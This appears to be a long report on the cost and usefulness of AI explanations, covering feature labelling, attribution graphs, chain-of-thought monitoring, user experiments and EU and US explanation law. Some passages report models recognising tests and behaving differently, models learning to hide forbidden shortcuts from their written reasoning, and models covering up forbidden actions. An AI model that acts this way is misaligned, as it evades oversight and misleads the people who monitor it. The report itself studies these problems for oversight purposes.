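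Checking labels can still account for most of the cost. A 2025 project spent about $50 on 540 features, including $45 on checking the labels. At that rate, over 9 cents per feature, 1.5 million features would cost about $139,000, not far below the old figure.

### What cheap labels miss

Some labels are too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A label that mentions only "stop" would be too broad because it would include many false cases, while one that mentions only "don't" would miss the cases with "won't". Labels also tend to be too narrow when the labelling model is shown only the passages where the feature is most active, because weaker cases can look different.

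Other features are hard to interpret from the text that activates them. EleutherAI found one that was active on various prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks, and that made words such as "she" and "her" more likely to come next. A labelling model given only the input passages has almost no chance of identifying this effect, which someone investigating gender bias would want to know about. When EleutherAI gave the labelling model a list of the words that the feature promotes, it identified the pattern.

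EleutherAI also had a model write new sentences intended to activate a feature, using only the feature's label. For a significant fraction of the labels, none of the sentences activated the feature. This may be partly due to the model that wrote the sentences.

The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses more computing for each label. It writes a label, makes up sentences that should activate the feature and others that shouldn't, runs them through the model, and revises the label based on the failures. For one feature, the ordinary one-pass label described knowledge and understanding of technology and troubleshooting but missed that the text was in French. The revised label described informal French in that context.

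With GPT-4o mini, this took 13 model calls per feature instead of one, and nearly three minutes instead of seven seconds. It cost 34 times as much, though still only $0.006 per feature. Applying it to all 30 million features of Gemma Scope would cost about $183,000, compared with roughly $5,400 for one-pass labels.

It is less clear how much revision improves the labels. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked each first label against its revisions using seven measures. A revised label came top for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each feature had up to four revised labels. With four revisions, all as good as the first label, one of them would come top 80% of the time by chance. The results therefore don't show that a typical revision is better than the first attempt, and with GPT-4o mini the typical revision seems to have been worse. The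 extra money does buy several labels to choose from and a test for choosing between them.

Stronger models also cost more. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando project $0.12 per feature for GPT-5.4, but their projection for GPT-4o mini is only a third of the cost they measured. If the GPT-5.4 projection is too low by the same factor, the real cost is closer to $0.40 per feature, or around $12 million for all of Gemma Scope.

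### Reading the result

Even if Gemma Scope's 30 million labels were perfect, reading them at five seconds each would take over 41,000 hours, or about twenty years of full-time work. The reader would then know what the features respond to, but little about how the model combines them.

In practice, people search the dictionary of features instead of reading all of it. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system compares the features' activity on two groups of texts and picks out those that differ most. A search for features related to the Romance languages returned 2,453 candidates, and an automatic check kept 18 of them. For an auditor with a particular question, searching is much more practical than reading a whole global explanation, but it finds only what the auditor thought to ask about.

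Sparse autoencoders also miss some features, McDougall and colleagues note, since larger dictionaries find features that smaller ones lack. An auditor who searches for a feature and finds nothing therefore can't conclude that the model has no such concept. Researchers don't yet agree on how to measure a dictionary's quality.

### Whether anyone needs a dictionary

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers may be able to skip this expense. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents the essay as a working hypothesis. He claims that neurons looked like jumbles of unrelated concepts mainly because early models were flawed and the tools for studying them were weak.

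The evidence comes partly from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Cammarata treats a neuron's high and low activity as separate cases and estimates that about 90% of these cases have one main function, though many also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

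Part of the difference depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the abbreviation "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself". Cammarata treats this as one job that grew, but an auditor who wanted a precise label might count three jobs. Cammarata also says the percentages change with the threshold for weak activity.

If the hypothesis holds up, the owner of a model could avoid the computing and storage that projects like Gemma Scope required. The neurons would still need labels, and someone would still have to work out how they combine.

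### Making an attribution graph

A feature's label describes what the feature responds to in general. To explain a single output, a researcher can trace the features that led to it, producing an attribution graph. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives a well-known example, in which the model answers "Austin" when prompted for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph shows "Dallas" activating features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce the answer.

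Making such a graph requires transcoders, a variant of the sparse autoencoder. Each layer of a language model contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a part that processes each token separately. A transcoder approximates the second part using learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. A researcher needs trained transcoders for every layer before drawing the first graph.

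With those in place, the work goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record which features are active on each token.
2. Hold the attention pattern fixed at what it was during that run. McDougall and colleagues explain that the direct links between features then become linear, so a feature's contribution is simply its strength multiplied by the weight of the link.
3. Calculate the contributions of features to later features and to the output.
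4. Remove the features and links that have little influence on the output.
5. Read the labels of the remaining features, group similar ones and work out what the model did.
6. Test the account by suppressing or replacing some of the features in the model itself. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

Suppose the Texas feature has strength 5 and its link to "Austin" has weight 0.8. It adds 5 × 0.8 = 4 to the score for "Austin". A feature for naming capitals, with strength 6 and a link of weight 0.5, adds 3. A feature that adds only 0.01 can be left out.

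The pruning matters because there are so many links. A model with 26 layers and 50 active features per token in each layer has 26,000 active features on a prompt of 20 tokens. If each can affect any feature in a later layer, on the same token or a later one, there are about 170 million possible links. Doubling the prompt's length nearly quadruples that number. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* warns that this kind of analysis can take a very large amount of computing, especially for bigger models, and suggests using transcoders with 16,000 features instead of 262,000. The graph then takes less computing but shows coarser concepts.

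### Hours of expert reading

A computer does the first four steps, but the last two have needed a person. In March 2025 Anthropic said that understanding these graphs took "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. A later estimate was about two hours for an expert. At that rate, explaining 1,000 of a chatbot's answers would take about 2,000 hours, or one person's working year. Answers from longer conversations would probably take more time to explain.

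So this local explanation has both a high marginal cost and a large fixed cost. Drawing the graph requires transcoders for the whole model, which is global work. An organisation that explains only a handful of outputs still bears the full fixed cost, unless it uses an open model for which someone else has already trained transcoders.

Cross-layer transcoders take more computation to train but leave fewer features for a person to read. They learn features for all the layers together, so one feature can replace several near-copies in successive layers. McDougall and colleagues compared this design with one that learns each layer's features separately, using the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters. The cross-layer version needed fewer features to account for the same share of the influence on the output. But its number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. The amount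 of computation would too, but special software makes it grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Google DeepMind trained full cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest models in the family.

Researchers are also trying to automate this analysis. One team had spent about a day working out by hand how a small model closes quotation marks in computer code, and had identified four important neurons. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's automatic system found two of them in under two minutes. It missed one that responds to both kinds of quotation mark, because it searched for differences between the two, and another whose effect appears in a part of the model it didn't measure.

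This was an easy case because the model's makers had forced most of its connections to zero, which makes the neurons easier to interpret. The system also found single neurons, whereas an expert reading an attribution graph has to explain how dozens of features work together. The result suggests that software can speed up the search for relevant parts, but not yet that it can replace the expert's two hours of reading.

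### Turning activations into sentences

Natural language autoencoders, which appeared in May 2026, explain activations more directly. Like a sparse autoencoder, they compress an activation and then rebuild it, but the compressed form is ordinary text. One language model writes a description of the activation, and another reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

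Like the amortised explainers for Shapley values, this method requires training in advance. The owner trains the two models once for each model to be explained. Because both are language models, training them takes much more computation than fitting one shallow sparse autoencoder. After that, each explanation is written in readable sentences, so nobody has to label features or interpret a graph.

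The computing needed to produce explanations depends on how much of an output someone wants explained. Suppose each description is 100 tokens long. Describing the activations at one layer for every token of a 500-token answer takes 50,000 tokens, a hundred times the length of the answer. An investigator who needs descriptions for only the ten tokens around a suspicious decision has to generate 1,000.

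The descriptions can be wrong, because the reward depends on whether the second model can rebuild the activation and doesn't check each statement separately. A description may get the topic right, which helps the reconstruction, and add a false detail, which hurts it little. Readers can't easily tell which parts are correct. They may also check sentences less carefully than a list of features, because sentences look more trustworthy.

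Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on such tools. Lindsey adds that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### A model's own written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This probably takes less computing and labour than any other local explanation, since the model produces the text anyway and nobody has to train a dictionary or a second model. The remaining work is reading the text. A person can read 1,000 words in about four minutes, compared with two hours for an attribution graph, and another language model can screen the reasoning from thousands of conversations.

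A model's written reasoning may be an unfaithful explanation, because it can leave out how the model reached its answer. It is most informative on complicated tasks that the model can't do without writing down intermediate steps, and there are fewer of these as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

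Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. If a developer penalises a model for writing about a forbidden shortcut, the model may learn to stop mentioning the shortcut while still taking it. The reasoning would then look better and take the same effort to read.

An organisation can use a model's written reasoning for routine checks and keep the methods that take more computing and labour for cases that matter more. Choosing those cases is difficult. If the reasoning looks harmless because the model left something out, an organisation that investigates only suspicious reasoning will miss the outputs that need a closer look. Checking a random sample as well would reduce this problem.

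### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

Google DeepMind and Anthropic did much of the work described above, and both have since moved away from trying to explain a whole model. Their costs were high, but they mostly give other reasons for the change.

On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to a more pragmatic approach. They now try to solve problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well and where their skills are especially useful, and they measure progress by experiment. They believe this approach has already proved more promising.

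Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, possibly because the model recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers therefore used steering (changing the model's activations in a chosen direction) to try to weaken that recognition and see how the model behaved. They could work on this specific question about one model without a complete account of how the model works. Neel Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* also names this case as an influence.

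Cost contributed indirectly to this change. McDougall and colleagues say that full sets of dictionaries remain expensive compared with techniques such as steering, so a team that gets a useful answer from steering has less reason to build one. But a shortage of computing can't be the whole explanation, because Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, with its 110 petabytes of data, less than three weeks after announcing the change. In that release, the team said it had made basic research on such tools a lower priority but hoped other researchers would find them useful.

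Anthropic's statement came a year later, on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly pursued a full understanding of the mechanisms inside neural networks and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Lindsey gives the difficulty of a complete account as a reason for the change. This concerns feasibility, but it overlaps with cost because a difficult task takes more labour. Lindsey doesn't estimate that cost.

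The other reasons concern urgency. Models' written reasoning is becoming a less dependable way to catch problems, so Anthropic wants monitors that look at activations directly. Its models have also been involved in serious incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. The company needs to find out what caused these incidents and tell the public.

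Investigations of this kind need local explanations, because they depend on what the model was doing internally when it took a particular action. Two hours of expert reading per output is far too much for a company that has to explain every answer, but it is a small part of the work of investigating an attack on someone else's computers.

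## Experiments on what explanations cost and give their readers

An expert may spend two hours reading an attribution graph, but most people who receive explanations are customers, patients or staff with only a few minutes. Experiments have measured how long these readers spend on explanations, how well they understand them, and whether they make better decisions afterwards. Only a few experiments compare global and local explanations directly, and neither type has performed clearly better.

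### A lemonade stand and its adviser

Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021), in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, tested whether an explanation makes people more willing to follow a financial adviser and to pay for its advice. Their 449 online participants ran an imaginary lemonade stand for two weeks of game time. Each day they saw a weather forecast and the price of lemons, and decided how many cups to make. They earned game coins worth two US cents each. From the third day, an adviser recommended a number after they had chosen their own, and they could switch to it.

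Everyone got the same quality of advice. Only the wording around the recommended number differed:

| Group | What participants read |
|---|---|
| Human expert | A human adviser recommends this number |
| No explanation | An algorithm recommends this number |
| Global | The algorithm uses several years of data from lemonade stands |
| Feature-based | As global, plus the player's previous sales and market demand |
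| Performance-based | As global, plus "with 90 percent certainty" |

On the first day of advice, 73% of the performance-based group followed it, compared with an average of 57% in the groups given other explanations. The adviser then made perfect predictions for several days, and adoption across all groups rose to 85.5%. On day 7 it recommended ten cups, but nobody bought any. Adoption the next day fell by 41% in the group with no explanation, 21% in the performance-based group and 16% in the feature-based group. The drop in the global group was not clearly different from the drop in any other algorithm group.

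At the end, participants offered an average of 1.0 coin (about 2 cents) for further advice from the algorithm without an explanation and 1.8 coins (about 3.5 cents) with one. The increase was statistically significant for the global and performance-based wordings and just short of significance for the feature-based one.

The feature-based wording was a slightly longer global explanation, although Ben David and colleagues meant it to resemble a local one. It was the same every day and gave no reason for recommending six cups today rather than four. The smaller falls after the failure also only just reached statistical significance, among dozens of comparisons. The result on price is more robust. It shows that a few words that take little effort to produce can benefit the seller by making people offer more money for advice that is no better.

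### One rule or all the rules

Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) compared local and global explanations more directly in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*. They showed 49 people predictions of heart disease risk from small decision trees. The local explanation gave the one rule that applied to the patient, such as an unhealthy weight combined with heavy drinking. The global explanation listed every rule that leads to a prediction of high risk, then identified the one that the patient met.

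Each participant saw two patients with local explanations, two with global ones, and one with a list of features chosen by SHAP. They ticked the features they thought mattered to the model before and after reading each explanation. They also rated each explanation, and the table gives these ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Local, small tree | Local, larger tree | Global, small tree | Global, larger tree |
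|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordiness | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Felt understanding | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Share of features marked wrongly | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

Participants found the global explanations about twice as wordy as the local ones and made more than twice as many mistakes with them, but felt they understood both equally well. Most preferred the global explanations. When Sivaprasad and colleagues grouped participants by their answers, 38 were in groups that rated the global explanations highest for completeness and understanding, and 11 were in a group that favoured the local ones.

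Some of the extra mistakes come from the scoring. The correct answer after a local explanation was the few features in one rule, but after a global explanation it was every feature in the tree, so readers who ticked only the features that mattered for the patient lost marks. Wording also caused mistakes. Some rules used the words "even if" for a feature that looked healthy in a high-risk patient, and around half of the readers or more left that feature out, with both local and global explanations.

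Participants in the experiment also never had to predict the model's behaviour for another patient, the task for which a global explanation should be most useful. They only rated how well they thought they could do it.

### Both explanations at once

An organisation could provide both global and local explanations and let readers choose. Radensky, Downey and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, tried this with a system that recommends computer science papers. The global explanation listed the 80 terms most closely related to a person's feed, and the local one gave two to four terms behind a single recommendation. Thirty researchers took part in each of two experiments.

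In an experiment by Radensky and colleagues, participants had up to 15 minutes to improve a feed on a topic of their own. Those with both local and global explanations felt better able to say how the system should change than those with only one kind, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Nine participants said they had forgotten or rarely used the local explanations, while only one said this of the global explanation. The screen layout may partly explain this gap.

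In the other experiment, participants judged whether each of six recommendations was relevant, then put three new papers in the order they expected from the system. Accuracy was about the same whichever explanations they had. On one of the two topics, people with both explanations took longer to judge the recommendations than people with either one alone. People with both also took longer on the ordering task than people with only the global explanation. These timings are weak evidence that reading two explanations takes longer than reading one, though it makes sense that it would. They come from 22 people, Radensky and colleagues had not planned the comparison, and a follow-up study did not support the result.

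### Medicine, criminal justice and credit

*Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* tested a global explanation, a set of example diagnoses that participants saw before a simulated medical diagnosis. The examples changed how well people felt they understood the AI system overall, but during the diagnosis these participants were no more satisfied than people who had no explanation. Simple bar charts of how likely each outcome was seemed to help.

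In the experiment reported in *Explaining Models* (2019), people judged the fairness of predictions about reoffending. Local explanations were better at exposing unfairness in a particular case. Global explanations made the predictions seem fairer to people who already trusted machine learning to be fair. A public body that publishes only a global explanation might therefore reassure people who already have that trust, without helping anyone notice an unfair decision.

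Other experiments have had mixed results from adding a global explanation to a local one. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found studies in which it improved understanding and kept people from trusting the model too much, and others in which it only increased their workload. The survey suggests that the result depends on the task. When a model predicts reoffending from a table of facts, a reader can't easily see how those facts lead to the prediction, so it helps to know how each one usually affects it. There is less need for this when a model classifies a text, because the reader can look at the text itself.

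Health professionals mostly ask for local explanations, according to *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a systematic review. But the explanations they ask for may not be the ones that help them most. In the heart disease experiment, most people preferred the explanations they got wrong more often.

Some experiments combine global and local explanations in a way that makes their separate effects hard to measure. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) gave one group of its 196 participants accuracy percentages and the other group the same percentages plus visual explanations that were both local and global. In *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), which covered loan refusals, participants who saw which changes would have led to approval also saw a general ranking of the model's inputs. The study can therefore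 show what the local explanation adds to the global one, but not the local explanation's effect on its own.

### Seconds per line

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured reading time more precisely. They recruited 900 people for six experiments about recommending food or medicine to imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each explanation was a set of if-then rules. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or work out whether changing one fact would make a difference. In effect, they were deriving local answers from a small global explanation.

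Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time readers took to answer correctly, although this effect was statistically clear in only one of the two settings. Each new concept they had to learn added about six seconds. Going from two lines to ten added about eight seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about 24. These delays are small for one reader, but if a lender sends eight extra lines to 60,000 applicants, the applicants will together spend about 133 hours reading them.

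Participants took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out each time. A lender that defines "adverse credit event" at the top of a letter and then reuses the term may make the letter shorter but slower to read.

People usually took 14 to 21 seconds longer to work out the effect of a changed fact than to predict a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. A refused applicant faces a similar task when using a published scorecard to find out what would have led to approval.

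Longer explanations did not clearly reduce accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed. They also analysed only 367 of the 900 participants, mainly because the rest failed the practice questions. Some were rushing to get paid, but others may have found the rules too hard, so the results probably understate how hard the general public would find them.

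Explanations can also save effort. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of a method that suggests which settings to try next. When participants were given explanations as rules, their average rating of the task's mental demand was 59 out of 100, compared with 64 without explanations, and their average rating of the effort was 55, compared with 61. Practice may account for some of this, because the same people did the task with and without explanations. In two of the three experiments in *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol* (2023), people responded faster to texts with highlights taken from a model's internal attention scores than to texts with random highlights. However, random highlights may themselves slow readers down.

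Readers also get faster with practice. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compares written and visual explanations of chest X-rays, found that participants spent less time per image as they went on.

### More trust in wrong advice

An explanation wastes the reader's time if it doesn't improve the decision. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found 13 studies of whether explanations helped clinicians perform better with AI. Performance improved in five, stayed the same in six and got worse in two.

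Explanations can persuade people to accept bad advice. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants. People who saw an explanation for each recommendation were more likely to accept the recommendation, even when it was wrong. These were local explanations, so an organisation using them would have to pay for each one and would get worse decisions when the AI was wrong.

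In the same line of research, people accepted more wrong advice even when the explanations were fluent and written by humans. Language models now produce explanations that read much like these, and there is little reason to expect better results unless they also make mistakes easier to spot.

A rise in trust is therefore not a benefit in itself. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, three kinds of local explanation all increased clinicians' trust in a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate, but whether that is good depends on how often the model is right. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that researchers often measure trust as a general attitude, when they need to compare people's judgements with the system's performance on particular cases. An explanation of incorrect advice should lower trust, and some studies in the medical review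 did find that clinicians trusted the AI less when it explained such advice.

A confidence figure can also change how much people rely on an AI system. The 288 participants in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) relied on the system more, and reported less mental effort, when its confidence was high. The figure takes far less time to read than an explanation, but it helps only if the system is right more often when its confidence is high.

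### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong advice because checking it isn't worth the trouble. In many earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much work as doing the task alone. If explanations made checking much easier, people should catch more mistakes. A simple version of the idea is

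value of checking = chance that the advice is wrong × reward for getting it right − effort of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was usually right four times out of five. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

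The studies varied the effort and the reward:

- **Difficulty of the maze.** In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference. In large mazes, which take a lot of work to solve alone, people with the path accepted fewer wrong answers.
- **Difficulty of the explanation.** Some participants got the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right". They accepted more wrong answers than people with the highlighted path, and about as many as people with no explanation.
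- **Visibility of the mistake.** In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.
- **Reward.** People accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned 50 cents instead of one cent. If the AI is wrong one time in five, a successful check is worth 10 cents on average at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower.

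In the last study, participants could solve a maze with an explanation or earn more by solving it without one. They gave up about 19 credits (just under two cents) more per maze for a highlighted path than for written directions. This is one of the few direct measurements of what an explanation is worth to its reader.

These results are good evidence that explanations can help, but a path through a maze is an unusually helpful explanation, because anyone who follows it to the exit without crossing a wall has proved that the answer is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that Shapley values give only a rough idea of what influenced the output and don't necessarily show whether it is correct. A caseworker who reads that a model refused a loan because of an unpaid debt can look for the debt in the file, but they have nothing to look up if the explanation is a Shapley value of −0.042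 for income.

Designers can also force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but also less likely to accept correct advice. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

### People who don't want an explanation

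In everyday use, people often don't want to spend time on explanations. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) cites interviews and diary studies with users of media recommenders and search suggestions. These users could make sense of the systems without explanations and rarely wanted any, and reading one could take more effort than it was worth. For example, someone who dislikes a suggested film can pick another.

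Clinicians have more at stake, but they don't always want an explanation either. In the interviews in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a nurse saw less need for one when a system assigns a bed than when it helps diagnose pneumonia. Another interviewee thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff. The HIV clinicians in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* were also selective about when they looked for explanations.

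*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which people who had to decide quickly were less interested in global explanations in particular. An organisation could save readers' time by showing explanations only on request. This wouldn't change its legal obligations to them, and people who don't realise that anything is wrong wouldn't know to ask.

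### Short tasks and small stakes

Most of the experiments paid people a few dollars for less than half an hour. Participants who could lose only a few cents may skip an explanation they would study closely if it concerned their own mortgage. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that a larger reward made people more careful, but they warn that their results may not apply to decisions with serious consequences.

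The participants were also often unlike the people who would need the explanations. In the heart disease experiment, 82% were aged 18 to 30, while the patients they read about were 60 or older. Simplified tasks are also a problem. Liao and colleagues cite evidence that how well people can predict a model's output from an explanation is a poor guide to how much the explanation will help them in real work.

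Short experiments may understate the benefit of global explanations in particular, because readers can study a global explanation once and use it many times. Suppose a caseworker spends ten minutes reading one and then saves five seconds on each file. The caseworker recovers the time after 120 files, perhaps within a few weeks. In Radensky and colleagues' timed experiment, participants judged only nine papers with each type of explanation, and Sivaprasad and colleagues' participants used each global explanation for only one patient.

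## What laws require and what organisations report paying

Experiments with readers haven't settled whether global or local explanations work better, but many organisations can't choose freely because the law requires one or both. Duties to explain a whole system fall mostly on the company that makes it, while duties to explain a single output usually fall on the organisation that uses the system to make decisions about people. The official figures for the cost of documenting a whole system are forecasts made before anyone had to comply, and they leave out the cost of answering individuals.

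| Duty | Kind | Who receives the explanation | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for high-risk systems (EU AI Act) | Global | Authorities | Not yet |
| Instructions for high-risk systems (EU AI Act) | Global | The organisation using the system | Not yet |
| Documentation for general-purpose models (EU AI Act) | Global | Authorities and companies that build on the model | Yes, with extra time for older models |
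| Reasons for refusing credit (United States) | Local | The applicant | Yes |
| Access to information about automated decisions (EU data protection law) | Mostly local | The person concerned | Yes |
| Explanation of individual decisions (EU AI Act, Article 86) | Local | The person concerned | Formally yes, but probably with little effect so far |
| Rules for government algorithms (France) | Both | The public and the person concerned | Yes |

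### Documents about a whole system

The AI Act, an EU regulation from 2024, sets its most detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists many of these systems, including those for credit scoring, recruitment, school admissions and life insurance pricing. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must write technical documentation before putting the system on the market, covering its general logic, main design choices, training data and test results. The provider must also keep the documentation up to date, so part of the cost recurs with each new version.

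The deployer (the organisation that uses the system) gets instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits. Where applicable, they must also describe any functions that help explain the system's outputs. A bank that buys a scoring system may have to give its customers local explanations that it can't produce without the supplier's help, so it should check for these functions before signing the contract.

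The European Commission's original proposal for the Act required only global explanations. Maxwell and Dumas criticised this in their 2023 report for CERRE, arguing that local explanations would be essential for human oversight, safety and fundamental rights. They also found that EU rules for online platforms require a global explanation of the "main parameters", while the proposed directive on platform workers required reasons for individual decisions. A delivery company could therefore owe its customers a global explanation and its couriers local ones.

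### Reasons for one person

In the United States, the rule on credit refusals (12 CFR 1002.9) requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. A lender can't just tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. It normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. It can include the reasons in that notice, or tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them.

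EU law relies more on people requesting explanations. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects. The organisation usually has a month to answer and normally can't charge.

The two systems can lead to very different costs. Suppose a lender refuses 20,000 applicants, and an employee needs half an hour to write each explanation. If 1% of the refused applicants ask for one, the work takes 100 hours, and the lender might reasonably do it by hand. If the lender sends reasons to all 20,000, the work takes 10,000 hours, so it will almost certainly pay for software instead. An American lender could also wait for requests, but it would then have to be ready for a sudden increase in requests.

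Article 86 of the AI Act also gives individuals the right to have a deployer explain a high-risk system's role in a decision about them and the main elements of that decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except safety components of critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

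This right goes further than the GDPR because it applies even when a human made the final decision. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the Austrian social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) argue that the right should cover any use of a system's output that can substantially influence the result. They also think a deployer can't avoid the duty to explain by claiming it used a high-risk system only for a minor step.

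Article 86 may add little in credit scoring, since it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that the ruling removed much of the need for a separate right.

### Which AI Act duties apply in December 2026

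The AI Act's general start date remained 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force a week before that date, postponed most rules for high-risk systems. The postponed rules now start on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

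The postponement covers technical documentation, instructions for use and log-keeping, so a lender that uses an AI credit scoring system in December 2026 doesn't yet have any of these duties under the AI Act. It still has to follow the GDPR.

By contrast, makers of general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, have had documentation duties since August 2025, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out that the new regulation did not suspend them. Companies have until August 2027 to document models released before August 2025. The documents describe things such as the model's design, training data and computing. They don't have to include anything like a full set of learned features, so companies can comply without the kind of interpretability work described earlier.

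It is harder to tell whether anyone can already use Article 86. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places it in Chapter IX of the Act, and the postponement covers only three sections of Chapter III. On a literal reading, the right has therefore existed since 2 August 2026.

There are two reasons to doubt that the right in Article 86 has much effect yet. First, it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. Second, the amended Act applies to operators of a system that was on the market before the new start date in December 2027 only if the system's design changes significantly from that date onwards. The operator of any credit scoring system now in use can therefore argue that the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Article 86, don't yet apply. That seems to be the better reading, but a court could disagree.

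The exemption also gives companies a reason to postpone improvements. A provider that releases a system in November 2027 can keep selling it without the new documentation until it makes a significant change to the design, and then it must comply in full. A good deal of money therefore depends on whether an update counts as routine retraining or a significant change of design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

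The GDPR may change as well. The amendments to the AI Act were part of a larger package, and usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI* forecasts agreement on the remaining parts in the first half of 2027.

### A refused phone contract worth €10 a month

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gives the fullest account of what an organisation owes one person under the GDPR. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, identified as CK, on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

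CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic. The company challenged the order, arguing that its method was a trade secret. It had told CK her score and that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that this information was not enough. The company provided nothing new, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because it thought the company had already complied, and CK sued again.

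The Vienna court that heard this case appointed an expert, who proposed that CK should receive:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the formula gave her on each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value
- a list of scores that the same method had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest

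This would have been a nearly complete global explanation plus CK's own figures. The court had good reason to want something that could be checked, because the information CK had received suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment used by the phone company had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month.

The Court of Justice held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation both of how the mechanism worked and of its result in her case. Even if the calculation is complicated, the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, because people need it to contest the decision.

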